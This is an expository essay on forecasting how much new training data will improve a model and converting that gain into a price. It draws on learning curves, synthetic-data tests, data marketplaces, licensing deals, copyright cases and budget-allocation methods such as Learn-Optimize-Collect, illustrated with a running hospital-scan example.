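Qi and colleagues recommend a pilot of 40 to 60 patients, because their better generators produced realistic microRNA data from about that many. For ordinary RNA, they first cut the measurements per patient from 60,660 to about 1,100. A scan has far more pixels than that, so a team fitting a generator to images from scratch would probably need a bigger pilot. But the existing alternatives are unimpressive. When Qi and colleagues tried an older formula on the breast-cancer problem, it gave a sample size of about 6,000 patients at a tolerance of 1% and four patients at 5%.

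Researchers have used a similar approach to plan statistical analyses. *Generative Synthetic Data for Causal Inference* (2026) builds a large pool of partly synthetic trial patients, draws samples of 100 to 1,000 from it, and records how far several methods' estimates of a treatment's effect are from the answer for the whole pool. This shows which method is least erratic at a given sample size. However, the samples and the answer they are checked against come from the same pool, so if it misrepresents real patients, both will be wrong.

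### Adding outside knowledge

The information objection applies to generators that learn only from the pilot. A simulator also uses the physics of the scanner, and a pretrained generator has learned from other people's data. Kulynych and colleagues regard this outside information as the main factor in whether synthetic data can add anything new. They cite a study in which image generators made a classifier more consistent across patient groups. The generators were trained on outside collections, including unlabelled images from the hospitals where the classifier would be used. Qi and colleagues found that pretraining on data from other cancers improved their generators at every pilot size they tried, and that it helped more when the other data were plentiful and similar to the pilot.

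*Foundation Priors* (2025) proposes treating the output of large pretrained models as prior belief, and suggests sample-size calculations as one use. That seems the right way to treat a forecast from such a model, because a belief can be well informed and still wrong about this particular hospital.

Some simulation errors also can't be detected without real data. Suppose the team's real scans include no case of some rare condition, and a simulator supplies 1,000 labelled ones. Ba and colleagues prove, for linear models, that the team then cannot tell from its data whether the simulation is correct or has a systematic error, because either would fit all the data it has. More synthetic scans don't help. The team needs real labelled cases of the condition, which it was hoping not to pay for until it had a forecast.

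The results are encouraging when the outside knowledge comes from studies of the same type. *In-context learning predicts clinical endpoints from bulk transcriptomes across diseases and platforms* (Wang, Purucker and colleagues, 2026) presents a model pretrained on 6 million prediction tasks built from public gene-activity profiles. One of its applications, the Planner, uses a 30-person pilot to forecast how accurate the model will be with a full study's data. It does this without synthetic patients, by measuring a short learning curve with 10 to 25 of the pilot's participants and extending it with a power law whose likely shape it takes from earlier studies.

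Wang and colleagues fixed the settings in advance and tested the Planner on 64 tasks it had not seen, with five pilots for each. They scored it by the rank correlation between predicted and recorded outcomes.

| Basis of the forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| The pilot's own score | 0.274 |
| Curve fitted to the pilot alone | 0.260 |
| Curve plus one prior for all types of task | 0.205 |
| Curve plus a prior for each type of task (the Planner) | 0.180 |

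Fitting a curve to data from 30 people was hardly better than assuming that more data would change nothing. Most of the improvement came from knowing the shape of learning curves in earlier studies. An average error of 0.180 is still large, equivalent to 0.09 of AUC for a yes-or-no outcome. But the Planner also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and they did so 75% of the time.

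The Planner also checks whether a pilot shows any signal by comparing its score with scores obtained after shuffling the labels. It found a signal in 16 of 20 real tasks and in 1 of 40 shuffled ones. A buyer who abandoned every project where it found no signal would have dropped four of the 20 real tasks, all of them wrongly if they were predictable with enough data.

### Tests of whether synthetic data help

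Some researchers have asked the reverse question, whether a synthetic dataset will help a model do a real task. A forecaster can use their methods to choose a generator.

*SynQuE* (Chen and Zhong, 2025) ranks synthetic datasets using only a small sample of unlabeled real inputs. One of its measures uses the same idea as SecureKL and ranks a dataset higher when a classifier is less able to tell it from the real inputs. Another uses a language model to describe how the synthetic and real data differ and then rate how real each example looks. In turning questions into database queries, training on the three top-ranked datasets gave an average accuracy of 38.4%, compared with 30.4% for datasets chosen indiscriminately. The best measure varied from task to task, and the rankings were less reliable for images.

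The hospital team could use such a measure to choose among three simulators, with its 100 early scans as the real sample. But the classifier's test, like SecureKL, favours copies, so a generator that had memorised the 100 scans would pass easily and yet be worthless for forecasting the gain from the next 10,000. The team should keep some of the early scans out of the generator's training data and compare its output with those.

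Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?*, argue that a simulator's output alone can't settle whether its data help, and that the developer has to test on real cases. Their aim is to use as few of these as possible. They train one model with the synthetic data and one without, then compare the two on one real case after another. The evidence grows like the money of a gambler who bets that the synthetic data help:

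Eᵢ = Eᵢ₋₁ × [1 + μᵢ(xᵢ − ½)],

where E₀ = 1, μᵢ is the size of the bet, and xᵢ is 1 if only the model with synthetic data gets case i right, 0 if only the other model does, and ½ if they do equally well. If the synthetic data are useless or harmful, the chance that E ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The developer can therefore check after every case and stop as soon as it does.

For example, suppose the added data would correct 5 scans in every 100 and spoil 1.8, a gain of 3.2 points. With μ = 1, each corrected scan multiplies E by 1.5 and each spoiled one halves it, so the team would need about 380 labelled test scans for E to reach 20. Reaching 20 would establish that there was some gain, but not that it was 3.2 points.

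Tao and colleagues also offer a faster test, which needed substantially fewer real cases in their experiments. The test assumes that the added data can't make the model worse on average, which is risky in medical imaging, where adding outside scans has lowered accuracy.

The slower test also works when the added data is real. The team could order a first batch of 1,000 real scans, train with and without them, and run the test on its validation scans. This would measure the gain instead of forecasting it, at the cost of one batch.

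### Registering forecasts before collection

None of these experiments compared a forecast made before collection with the gain that the collected data then brought. The Planner came closest, but its pilots were random samples from finished studies, so they could not differ from the later data in the way that early scans from a new machine might. An experiment to settle the matter could run like this:

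1. Recruit several dozen teams that are about to collect data, some from familiar sources and some from new ones.
2. Before collection, have each team fix its pilot sample, training procedure, validation set and planned sizes, and deposit them with a third party.
3. For each project, register forecasts of the marginal gain, with ranges, from a generator fitted only to the pilot and from a simulator or pretrained generator.
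4. Register simpler forecasts next to them: a power law fitted to the pilot, and the average gain from similar purchases in the past.
5. Collect the data, train as agreed and measure the gain on real validation cases.
6. Compare the errors of the forecasts, and how often the ranges contained the result.

The pilot-only generator is the most interesting method to test because it uses the same pilot as the power law. If it forecasts no better, its built-in assumptions have added nothing and a buyer can skip it. On 64 tasks, the Planner's advantage over plain curve fitting was 0.080 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.108), so a similar number of projects might be enough to detect a difference of that size, if their results are no noisier.

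At least some teams would have to collect data even when the forecast gain was small. If they collected only when it was large, the experiment could identify purchases that disappointed but not those that a forecast had wrongly ruled out. Few teams will pay for data they expect to be useless, so a funder would probably have to cover these cases, or the organisers could recruit teams that are committed to collecting anyway.

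A cheaper first step is to take large existing archives, hide all but the earliest few hundred examples, and use those examples as a pilot to forecast the gain from the rest. Using the earliest examples instead of a random sample would make the test reflect how real sources change over time. The test would be fair for a generator fitted only to the pilot. A pretrained generator may already have learned from the hidden part of a public archive, which would make its forecast look better than it is, so a fair test would need data collected after its training ended.

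## From predictive gain to a sum of money

Even a perfect forecast of the marginal gain is in points of performance, while the seller's price is in dollars. Appraisers face a similar problem with houses, patents and whole companies, and they have three approaches to it:

- The cost approach values an asset at what it would take to produce it again.
- The market approach uses the prices that buyers have recently paid for similar assets.
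- The income approach adds up the money the asset will earn or save, counting later years for less.

The cost approach limits what a buyer should pay for training data to the cost of producing equivalent data. Suppose a radiologist charges $200 an hour and labels ten scans an hour. The hospital team can get its own scans labelled for $20 each, so it has no reason to pay $25 each for equivalent labelled scans from elsewhere. A labelled scan may still be worth less than $20 to the team. The approach also fails for data that nobody can produce again, such as patient scans from ten years ago.

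A buyer can use the market approach to estimate what a seller might accept. However, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pricing the Unpriced Asset* that most data deals are private. Even a published price is hard to apply to another dataset, because licences differ in exclusivity, length and permitted uses. The price also reflects how much the data would help someone else's model.

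Only the income approach starts from the marginal gain. Blycha and colleagues consider its difficulties insurmountable for a company valuing data it already uses. The company earns money from its data, software, staff and customers together, and each makes the others more valuable, so it cannot tell which part of the income comes from the data. A buyer has an easier problem because it can hold everything else fixed and compare its income with and without the purchase. But a buyer considering several improvements can count the same gain twice. If new scans and a better pretrained model would each remove 2 points of error alone but only 2.5 together, the buyer cannot justify paying for 2 points from each.

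### What a scan is worth to the hospital team

Suppose each percentage point of error costs the hospital $60,000 a year in repeat scans and needless follow-up, and the team expects to use the model for three years. At a discount rate of 10%, removing one point is worth

60,000/1.1 + 60,000/1.1² + 60,000/1.1³ ≈ $149,000.

The team can multiply this by the gains from its learning curve:

| Growth in the dataset | Fall in error (points) | Worth of the new scans | Worth per new scan |
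|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 20,000 scans | 1.96 | $292,000 | $29 |
| 20,000 to 40,000 scans | 1.37 | $205,000 | $10 |

These figures are averages. On the same curve, the first new scan is worth about $50 and the 20,000th about $18. The $29 also has to cover every expense of using a scan, so if labelling costs $20, only $9 is left for acquiring the image, cleaning the data and retraining the model.

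The estimated worth of a scan is less sensitive to small changes in the validation results than the number of scans needed to reach an error of 10%. One more mistake among the 500 validation scans nearly doubled that number, but it lowers the worth of a scan only from $29 to $25, because the calculation uses the part of the curve closest to the measurements. The model's working life has a larger effect. Each of the first 10,000 new scans would be worth $11 if a new scanner made the model obsolete after one year, and $45 if the model lasted five years.

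The calculation assumes that every point is worth the same, so the team needs only the average of its forecast. If the clinicians will use the model only at an error of 10% or less, the team also needs the probability of reaching that target. Suppose an archive has an even chance of reducing the error by 4 points or by 1. At a constant rate, the average reduction of 2.5 points would be worth $373,000. But if only the 4-point reduction reaches the target, and the hospital gains $477,000 by reaching it and nothing otherwise, the archive is worth half of that, or about $239,000.

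A vague forecast can be costly. At $149,000 per point, if the team cannot tell whether an archive would remove 3.2 points or 0.3, it does not know whether to offer $477,000 or $45,000.

### Paying only for accuracy gained

A buyer could avoid forecasting the improvement by agreeing to pay afterward for each point gained. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019), in *A Marketplace for Data*, design a market on this principle. In their example, a logistics company wants to predict demand from records of foot traffic in shops. It does not know which shops' records would help, but it knows what bad predictions cost, so it can offer $1,000 for each percentage point of improvement.

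The marketplace sets its own price per point before the bid arrives. If the bid is at least that high, the marketplace trains a model on the full data. If the bid is lower, it first degrades the data by adding noise or deleting entries, more heavily the lower the bid. The buyer receives predictions from the model and never the data themselves. If G(z) is the gain in accuracy that a bid of z would bring, a buyer who bids b pays

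b × G(b) − ∫₀ᵇ G(z) dz.

The second term is a discount that makes it best for buyers to bid what a point is really worth to them. Suppose the marketplace's price is $100,000 a point, the full data would remove 2 points of the hospital's error, and the gain from degraded data shrinks in proportion to the bid:

| Bid per point | Points gained | Payment | Net benefit if a point is worth $149,000 | Net benefit if a point is worth $50,000 |
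|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1 | $25,000 | $124,000 | $25,000 |
| $100,000 | 2 | $100,000 | $198,000 | $0 |
| $149,000 | 2 | $100,000 | $198,000 | $0 |

A point is worth $149,000 to the hospital team, which loses by bidding low and gains nothing by bidding above the marketplace's price. A poorer hospital, to which a point is worth $50,000, loses by bidding high.

This arrangement moves the risk of useless data from the buyer to the sellers. That is reasonable for shops that record foot traffic anyway. Agarwal and colleagues assume sellers like these, who already have their data and cannot improve it. The arrangement is much less reasonable for a supplier that would have to scan 10,000 patients before finding out whether it will be paid.

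Payment by results also requires measuring the results precisely. With 500 validation scans, each scan that changes from wrong to right raises accuracy by 0.2 points, which the hospital team values at about $30,000. The buyer and seller would have good reason to argue over single scans, and the buyer could pay less by supplying a test that showed little benefit from the new data. Agarwal and colleagues assume that buyers do not alter their prediction tasks.

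They also leave out exclusivity. A hedge fund might pay a premium for data that no rival can buy, and the same improvement in its forecasts would be worth less if every fund had the data. They split the revenue among sellers using a version of the Shapley value, adjusted so that sellers can't earn more by copying a dataset.

### Fairshare pricing

In *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) let sellers set a price for each dataset, knowing how much each buyer would benefit. A buyer will pay up to the money value of what the dataset adds to their other purchases, or whatever is left in their budget if that is less. Zhang and colleagues prove that the seller's most profitable price always equals some buyer's maximum, because a seller charging slightly less than that could raise the price without losing a sale.

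Suppose one buyer would pay up to $300,000 and another up to $100,000. The seller earns the most by charging $300,000 and selling once, since two sales at $100,000 bring in only $200,000. If the second buyer's maximum were $180,000, the seller would charge that and sell to both, for $360,000. The buyer whose maximum sets the price pays either the dataset's full value to it or all that is left in its budget.

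Zhang and colleagues tested parts of this in simulated markets for mathematics problems, medical exam questions and physical reasoning. Three buyers, each with a small language model of up to about 1 billion parameters, bought 2,000 or 4,000 examples and trained on them. Buyers who valued examples by their word overlap with the target task, or by the direction in which each would move the model, generally got better models than those who valued all examples equally or at random. Valuing all examples equally cost the least, and valuing them by direction cost less than valuing them by word overlap.

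Another simulation ran for 100 periods with two buyers and ten sellers. Under fairshare prices, sellers earned the most throughout. The buyer with the larger budget did best over the whole run, while the one with the smaller budget was worse off at first and better off later. Under the three cheaper pricing rules, including one meant to imitate today's annotation platforms, sellers left and trade collapsed.

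The collapse follows almost directly from how Zhang and colleagues modelled the sellers. A seller paid 90% of the fairshare price has a 90% chance of staying each period, so the chance that the seller is still there is 35% after ten periods and practically zero after 100. Real annotators may leave more slowly, or new ones may replace them. The proof that buyers benefit from paying the full price also assumes that their budgets are on average smaller than the data's worth to them. Otherwise, a buyer could end up paying as much as the data is worth to them, and would then have no reason to care whether the seller came back.

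Neither scheme solves the problem of converting predictive gain into money. Agarwal and colleagues require the buyer to know what a point is worth. In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues scale the valuation scores to between 0 and 1 and treat them as if they were money.

### Data on a company's balance sheet

A seller may offer an accounting valuation to support its price. Under IAS 38, the international accounting standard for intangible assets, a company can revalue an asset to its market price only if there is an active market, where the items are similar, buyers and sellers can be found at any time, and prices are public. Data have no such market, so a company that meets the standard's other conditions must record its data at production cost, less any reduction for age or lost value. Blycha and colleagues call this figure D-Val. It is a form of the cost approach, and an auditor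 can check it.

They add a second figure, A-Val, for use in negotiations:

A-Val = Cp × (log₁₀ Sz)^1.3 × e^(−Sc^β) × C × Ac × Pp × Ap × Av^t / No.

The inputs come from very different places:

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Production cost (Cp) | The company's accounts |
| Gigabytes (Sz), organisations with access (Sc), owners (No), age in years (t) | Counts and records |
| Completeness (C) and accuracy (Ac) | Checks of the records |
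| Rivalry (β), the harm from others having the same data | The valuer's judgement, from the type of data and its regulation |
| Yearly growth or decline in value (Av) | The valuer's judgement |
| Premium for documented origin (Pp) and premium for an audit (Ap) | Both provisionally set at 1.2 |

None of these inputs measures a model's performance, not even "accuracy", which here means the share of records that are correct. Two archives with the same inputs would have the same A-Val even if training on one halved the hospital team's error and training on the other raised it.

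The two premiums together add 44%. Blycha and colleagues base them on markets such as organic food and certified manufacturing, where certification adds roughly 15% to 40% to prices. They say the figures need testing against data sales, and propose estimating the less certain inputs from past transactions once enough exist. That could improve A-Val's predictions of prices, but not of marginal gains.

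One of their examples is a hospital network's database of 750,000 patient encounters, which cost $3.2 million to produce and which three drug companies have licensed. The formula gives $821,417, but because this is below D-Val, they report $3.2 million instead. With only one licensee and the same other inputs, the formula would give about $6.1 million. Dividing the value by more than seven because three companies have access makes sense if they are direct rivals, but not if the licensees don't compete. For example, a hospital's model would read scans equally well whether or not a hospital in another country had trained on the same ones.

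The formula has some odd consequences for a buyer. If a seller had spent twice as much to produce the same records, the dataset's calculated value would double. Re-saving scans at a higher resolution, so that they took up 1,000 gigabytes instead of 100, would raise their calculated value by 69%. When only one organisation has access, β has no effect, because 1 to any power is 1. Two of the three worked examples have only one such organisation, although Blycha and colleagues list β among the inputs that most need careful estimation.

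Their checks against actual prices are also loose. They value a retailer's customer database at $1.24 million and compare it with a similar one licensed for about $1.2 million a year. But they expect the retailer's database to earn only $185,000 to $247,000 a year in licence fees, about a fifth of the similar database's fee or less. The paper's title also names IAS 2, the standard for inventories, but the paper excludes data that a company holds for sale in the ordinary course of business, so the method would not cover a data broker's stock.

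### Prices that buyers have paid

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected these prices for existing content:

| Data | Reported price |
|---|---|
| HarperCollins books | $5,000 a title |
| Independent music | €0.30 to €2 a track |
| Video footage | $1 to $4 a minute |
| News Corp, licensed to OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years |
| Reddit, licensed to Google | $60 million a year |
| Dotdash Meredith, licensed to OpenAI | $16 million a year |

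The headline sums can overstate the cash paid. News Corp, for example, takes part of its payment as credit for using OpenAI's models. Most licences are non-exclusive, and exclusive ones cost more. Bargaining power also affects who is paid. In 17 of 24 major deals, the money went to a publisher or platform, and the people who created the material received none.

Suppliers of new expert data usually charge an hourly rate for the expert plus a fee for finding and managing them. Mercor, which connects AI companies with specialists, had annualized revenue of $450 million from this kind of work. Because the price is based on the cost of labour, two datasets that took the same number of hours cost about the same, regardless of how much each improves a model.

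Companies' internal files have recently become another source. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) summarises a November 2026 WIRED investigation into brokers seeking emails, documents, Slack messages and support tickets. Their pitches to companies mentioned one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, and one raised the possibility of $2 million. These offers were meant to attract sellers, and completed sales can be much smaller. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), the founder of a failed crypto start-up received about $25,000 for its code and expected perhaps $15,000 more for its workspace files.

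The largest public sale was a bankruptcy auction of Spirit Airlines' internal files. *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Google bid $10 million and Mercor bid $7.5 million. The files included about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, so Google's bid works out to 1.7 cents a message if the other documents are assigned no value. The blog post *Your Commits Are for Sale* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites a later court filing that listed 1.9 billion emails and 664 million chat items, which would lower the price to 0.4 cents. Because the price per message changes this much with the count, even for the same buyer and total, it is a poor guide to the value of another company's messages.

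Google also agreed to leave out employees' medical data, drug-test results and disciplinary records, and to let an independent assessor check that the remaining data did not identify anyone. A judge approved the sale in November 2026, still at $10 million (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*).

The auction price is better evidence than a broker's pitch, because two companies were willing to pay millions. But it does not reveal the marginal gain. Google may have expected the files to be worth far more than $10 million and needed only to outbid Mercor. Both companies may also have misjudged the files' value. MIT Technology Review noted that no company had published tests comparing training on such records with the alternatives.

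### Why a book can cost thousands and add almost nothing

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Meta's expert estimated that a single book changed a model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, which Meta described as no different from noise. Meta argued that a single book therefore had no economic value as training data, and that the authors had thus not lost a fee anyone would have paid.

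The authors replied that Meta had sought out books because they made good training data, and had explored licensing them before turning to pirated copies. They argued that a market for such licences existed or would develop, and that Meta had deprived them of it. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta. He held that copyright law does not protect authors from losing licence fees for this kind of use, and that these authors had too little evidence that Llama would harm sales of their books. His decision did not rest on the books being worthless, and he added that if AI companies need copyrighted works as much as they claim, they will find a way to pay for them.

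Meta's measurement and the authors' claim can both be right. Meta's figure is close to a leave-one-out value, which can be near zero for every item in a collection that is valuable as a whole. Suppose 500,000 books together improve a model by 2 points, and the developer values those points at $1 billion. The average book then adds 0.000004 points, which is too little to measure, but its share of the benefit is $2,000. The developer would lose almost nothing by failing to reach a deal with one author, but it would lose the full $1 billion if all the authors bargained together and no deal was reached.

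Legal risk can also set the price of training data. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over roughly 480,000 books, or about $3,000 each. Judge William Alsup had ruled that training on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement is wilful, so Anthropic could in theory have owed $72 billion. By settling, the authors avoided the risk of losing at trial or on appeal. The size of the payment therefore depended on how Anthropic had obtained the books and what a jury might do, not on how much the books had improved its models.

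Anthropic had also bought printed books, many of them second-hand, and scanned them, which Alsup found lawful. A model learns the same thing from a scanned copy as from a pirated one. The scanned copy cost the price of a used book plus the scanning, while the pirated copy cost about $3,000, which did not include permission to train on the book in future. HarperCollins's $5,000 licence does include that permission, and a buyer may reasonably pay for the legal certainty even if the book adds nothing measurable.

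The hospital team has to allow for the same risk. An archive that would remove 3.2 points of error is worth $477,000 to the team only if the other hospital has the right to sell its patients' scans. A 10% chance of having to withdraw the model at the outset would reduce that value by about $48,000, not counting legal costs.

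## Deciding what data to collect

Once a buyer has a forecast and a price for each source, they can decide how to divide a budget among the sources. By a rule from elementary economics, the best split is the one where the last dollar spent on each source brings the same gain. If the last dollar spent on labels brought a larger gain than the last dollar spent on an archive, the buyer could raise the score by moving a dollar from the archive to the labels.

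Suppose the hospital team has $100,000 to divide between labelling more of its own scans and buying from the other hospital's archive. Spending x thousand dollars on labelling raises accuracy by 2√x tenths of a point, and spending y thousand on the archive raises it by √y tenths. Another thousand dollars then brings about 1/√x tenths from labelling and 1/(2√y) tenths from the archive. The two are equal when x is four times y:

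| Spent on labelling | Spent on the archive | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $0 | 2.00 |
| $80,000 | $20,000 | 2.24 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | 2.12 |
| $0 | $100,000 | 1.00 |

An even split loses only 0.12 points, so the team does not need very accurate curves to divide its money sensibly. Ostapenko and colleagues address the simpler problem of finding the one source that gives the most utility if it receives the entire budget. In this example that would be labelling, and spending everything on it would lose 0.24 points. The best single source can also change with the budget, as it did when filtered medical text overtook rephrased text.

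The team can use the same rule to check whether $100,000 is the right budget. If a point is worth $149,000 to the hospital, the last $1,000 of the 80/20 split brings in about $1,700, so the team should ask for more money. It should ask for up to about $222,000 for labelling and $56,000 for the archive, because at those amounts the last $1,000 brings in just $1,000.

Gains per dollar can differ greatly from gains per example. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (2026) considers a planner with $1,000 to spend on data from patients at an urban and a rural clinic, which differ in price and in the kinds of patient they see. If the planner mainly needs patients with a rare condition, a clinic that charges $10 per patient and sees the condition in one patient in 100 costs $1,000 per useful case. A specialist clinic that charges $100 per patient and sees the condition in one patient in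 four costs $400 per useful case.

### Fixed costs and sources that need each other

The rule assumes that gains begin with the first dollar and shrink steadily after that. Suppose the archive required $30,000 of legal and technical work before the first scan arrived. The best split of the remaining $70,000 would gain 1.87 points, less than the 2.0 points from labelling alone. With these curves, the archive is worth opening only if the preparation costs less than $20,000. A team with several such sources has to work out the best split for each combination it might open, then compare the totals.

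Sources that help only together are harder to notice. Scans from a new scanner may be useless to the team without labels from radiologists who know the machine, and the labels are useless without the scans. The first dollar spent on either one alone then brings no gain. Since the two gains are equal, under the rule the team seems to have no reason to buy either. The team can avoid this mistake only by testing the two together.

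### Learn-Optimize-Collect

So far the team has known its gain curves exactly. Mahmood and colleagues, whose simulated purchases had shown how often plain extrapolation leads to buying too little, dealt with the uncertainty in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, which they extended in a journal version in 2025. Their method, Learn-Optimize-Collect (LOC), is for a buyer who must reach a target score. For a single purchase, it minimises

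c(q − q₀) + P × [1 − F(q)],

where q₀ is the number of examples the buyer has now, q the number after the purchase, c the price of an example and P the loss from missing the target. F(q) is the probability that q examples are enough.

To estimate F, the buyer measures a learning curve on the present data, resamples the measurements 500 times, fits a power law to each resample and reads off the amount of data it implies. The 500 answers, smoothed, give the distribution. If the buyer can purchase twice, the expected cost becomes

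c(q₁ − q₀) + c(q₂ − q₁) × [1 − F(q₁)] + P × [1 − F(q₂)],

because the buyer pays for the extra q₂ − q₁ examples only if q₁ turn out to be too few. After each purchase the buyer retrains the model, estimates F again and makes a new plan.

The hospital team's learning curve implied that it needed 37,000 scans in total. Suppose the uncertainty around that figure follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10,000, labelling a scan costs $20, and missing the target would cost the hospital $2 million:

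| Plan | Scans in total | Chance of missing the target | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the forecast amount | 37,000 | 50% | $1.54 million |
| Best single purchase | 54,000 | 5% | $0.97 million |
| Best plan with two purchases | 41,000, then 59,000 if needed | 1% | $0.77 million |

Buying the forecast amount fails half the time, even though the forecast is right on average. A team that can buy only once does best by adding scans until the price of one more equals the expected loss it prevents. Being able to buy again is worth about $200,000, not counting anything the team learns from the first batch.

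The penalty P is usually a guess, but the plan is not very sensitive to it once it is large. If missing the target cost ten times as much, the best single purchase would rise only from 54,000 scans to 64,000. At $477,000, on the other hand, the best single purchase would be none at all, because the scans would cost more than the failure. (The team's real uncertainty is also more lopsided than a bell curve.)

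Mahmood and colleagues tested LOC on six image datasets, with one, three or five rounds of buying and a wide range of targets. These are the results for four of the datasets from *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*. Overspending is the amount above the cheapest sufficient purchase, averaged over the targets that the buyer reached:

| Task | Rounds | Targets missed with plain extrapolation | Targets missed with LOC | Overspending with LOC |
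|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 classification | 1 | 56% | 4% | 99% |
| | 5 | 48% | 2% | 19% |
| ImageNet classification | 1 | 99% | 37% | 49% |
| | 5 | 56% | 2% | 10% |
| BDD100K segmentation | 1 | 77% | 12% | 203% |
| | 5 | 23% | 0% | 35% |
| nuScenes segmentation | 1 | 95% | 52% | 16% |
| | 5 | 62% | 0% | 4% |

Buyers who used LOC missed fewer than 10% of targets in 11 of the 18 combinations of dataset and number of rounds, while buyers who extrapolated a power law missed more than 30% in 15 of them.

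Part of this advantage comes from how the test was set up. For ImageNet, the penalty for missing the target was about 80 times the price of the entire dataset, so avoiding failure was worth almost any expense. Plain extrapolation aims exactly at the target and cannot take the penalty into account. The correction factor from the earlier simulations addresses the same weakness more crudely by making the buyer aim slightly high. Still, the experiment shows that knowing the uncertainty is not enough. A buyer who used the same distribution but simply bought the average amount it predicted missed 82% of the ImageNet targets after five rounds. As in the earlier work, the purchases were simulated along measured learning curves that never fall, so the tests could not show what happens when new data do harm.

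### Several kinds of data at once

When a buyer has several sources, LOC fits a separate power law to each and adds them up. This assumes that no source changes the value of another, so it doesn't hold for sources that duplicate each other or are useful only together.

The assumption may be tolerable in some settings. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) examines instruction tuning, a form of post-training. Knowing which sources were in a mixture explained 77%, 75% and 56% of the variation in accuracy in three sets of experiments. Allowing for interactions between pairs of sources raised the first two figures to about 85%. It lowered the third to 52%, presumably because there were too many interactions to estimate well. Which sources the developer added mattered more than how many. A rise in accuracy with the number of sources showed only that sources helped on average, so it did not justify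 adding all of them.

LOC's results with two sources are uneven. In one test, the buyer could get driving scenes with labels, or without them at a hundredth of the price. After five rounds, LOC missed 2% of targets and overspent by 86%, while extrapolation missed 21% and overspent by 15%. In another test, half the classes in CIFAR-100 cost 20 times as much as the other half. With one round, LOC missed 40% of targets. On the targets it reached, it spent an average of almost 43 times the minimum, even with the most expensive 1% of results excluded. Mahmood and colleagues expect a manager to use common sense to reject absurd plans. That should catch a plan to buy 10 million images, but it is less likely to catch one that is three times too large.

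Two further case studies are closer to the decisions that buyers face. In one, a classifier recognised 99 kinds of object, and the buyer wanted to add beavers but had no pictures of them. For the first purchase, the buyer borrowed the learning curve for dolphins, a similar class. With only that one purchase, LOC missed 8% of targets and plain extrapolation missed 89%. A hospital team planning to collect scans of a condition it has never recorded could likewise borrow the curve for a related condition. However, the result depends on choosing a suitably similar class, and the experiment tried only this pair.

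The other case study compared having a model label most driving scenes automatically with paying people to label the scenes on which the model was least confident. Automatic labelling was cheaper for target scores up to about 70, and human labelling was cheaper above that. The largest saving from automatic labelling, at a target of 58, equalled the price of 100,000 labelled images. These costs come from extrapolated curves, so the switch at about 70 is a forecast.

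### Choosing demonstrations for a robot

People often train robots by guiding them through a task many times. The developer must decide how many demonstrations to record and under which conditions, since a robot that folds towels well in one room may fail when the lighting or camera position changes. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (Zha, Badithela and colleagues, 2025) draws a learning curve for each such factor.

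To draw the curve for lighting, the developer removes every demonstration that varies the lighting, then adds them back in about four steps. At each step the developer trains a policy, the model that controls the robot, and measures how often the robot succeeds in unfamiliar conditions of every kind. The fitted curve is

success rate = 1 − a(n + m)^b,

where n is the number of demonstrations that vary the lighting, m is the number of all the others, and a and b are constants, with b negative. Extending the curve by K demonstrations gives the predicted gain from spending the whole budget on lighting. The developer repeats this for camera position, table height and the rest. None of this requires new demonstrations, though it does require many training runs, so Zha and colleagues usually combine factors in pairs.

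They considered two main ways to use the predictions, which were to spend the whole budget on the best pair or to divide it in proportion to the predicted gains. Neither is quite the equal-gain rule. In the hospital example, spending the whole $100,000 on labelling would gain 2.0 points and spending it all on the archive would gain 1.0, so a proportional split would give twice as much money to labelling as to the archive. That split would gain 2.21 points, very close to the best possible 2.24.

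On robots, however, concentrating the budget often worked better. In a task where a real robot put a computer mouse in a drawer, 100 more demonstrations of the best pair gave a success rate of 66.7%, compared with 33.3% for a proportional split. The proportional split was better on a simulated pick-and-place task, in which the factors were about equally important. Zha and colleagues recommend concentrating the budget only when one group of factors clearly stands out.

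They compared the curves with other ways of choosing demonstrations on five simulated tasks, using about 4,000 trials to evaluate each policy:

| Basis for choosing | Success with 20 more demonstrations | Success with 100 more |
|---|---|---|
| Factored scaling curves | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| Factor on which the robot fails most | 50.8% | 58.5% |
| Equal numbers for every factor | 48.1% | 55.4% |
| Re-Mix, an existing method for weighting data | 45.0% | 47.2% |

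The factor on which the robot fails most may not be the best choice, because more demonstrations will not necessarily reduce those failures. The curves are meant to predict whether they will.

On real robots, using the curves led to success rates up to 26 percentage points higher than the alternatives. Each policy had only about 15 trials, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 13 points, and a single gain of 26 points could be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern, because the results agree across four real tasks and with the much larger simulations.

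Measuring real success rates takes 10 to 20 robot runs for every point on every curve, so Zha and colleagues also tried a substitute that needs only pictures of the new scenes. It measures how closely the policy's internal representation of each new scene matches that of the nearest training scene. On three simulated tasks, it guided collection about as well as real success rates did, except when the task was pulling a cube with a tool, where it scored 73.4% against 83.4%. Zha and colleagues found their predictions less precise for large budgets and suggest recording part of the data, measuring again and then choosing the next factors.

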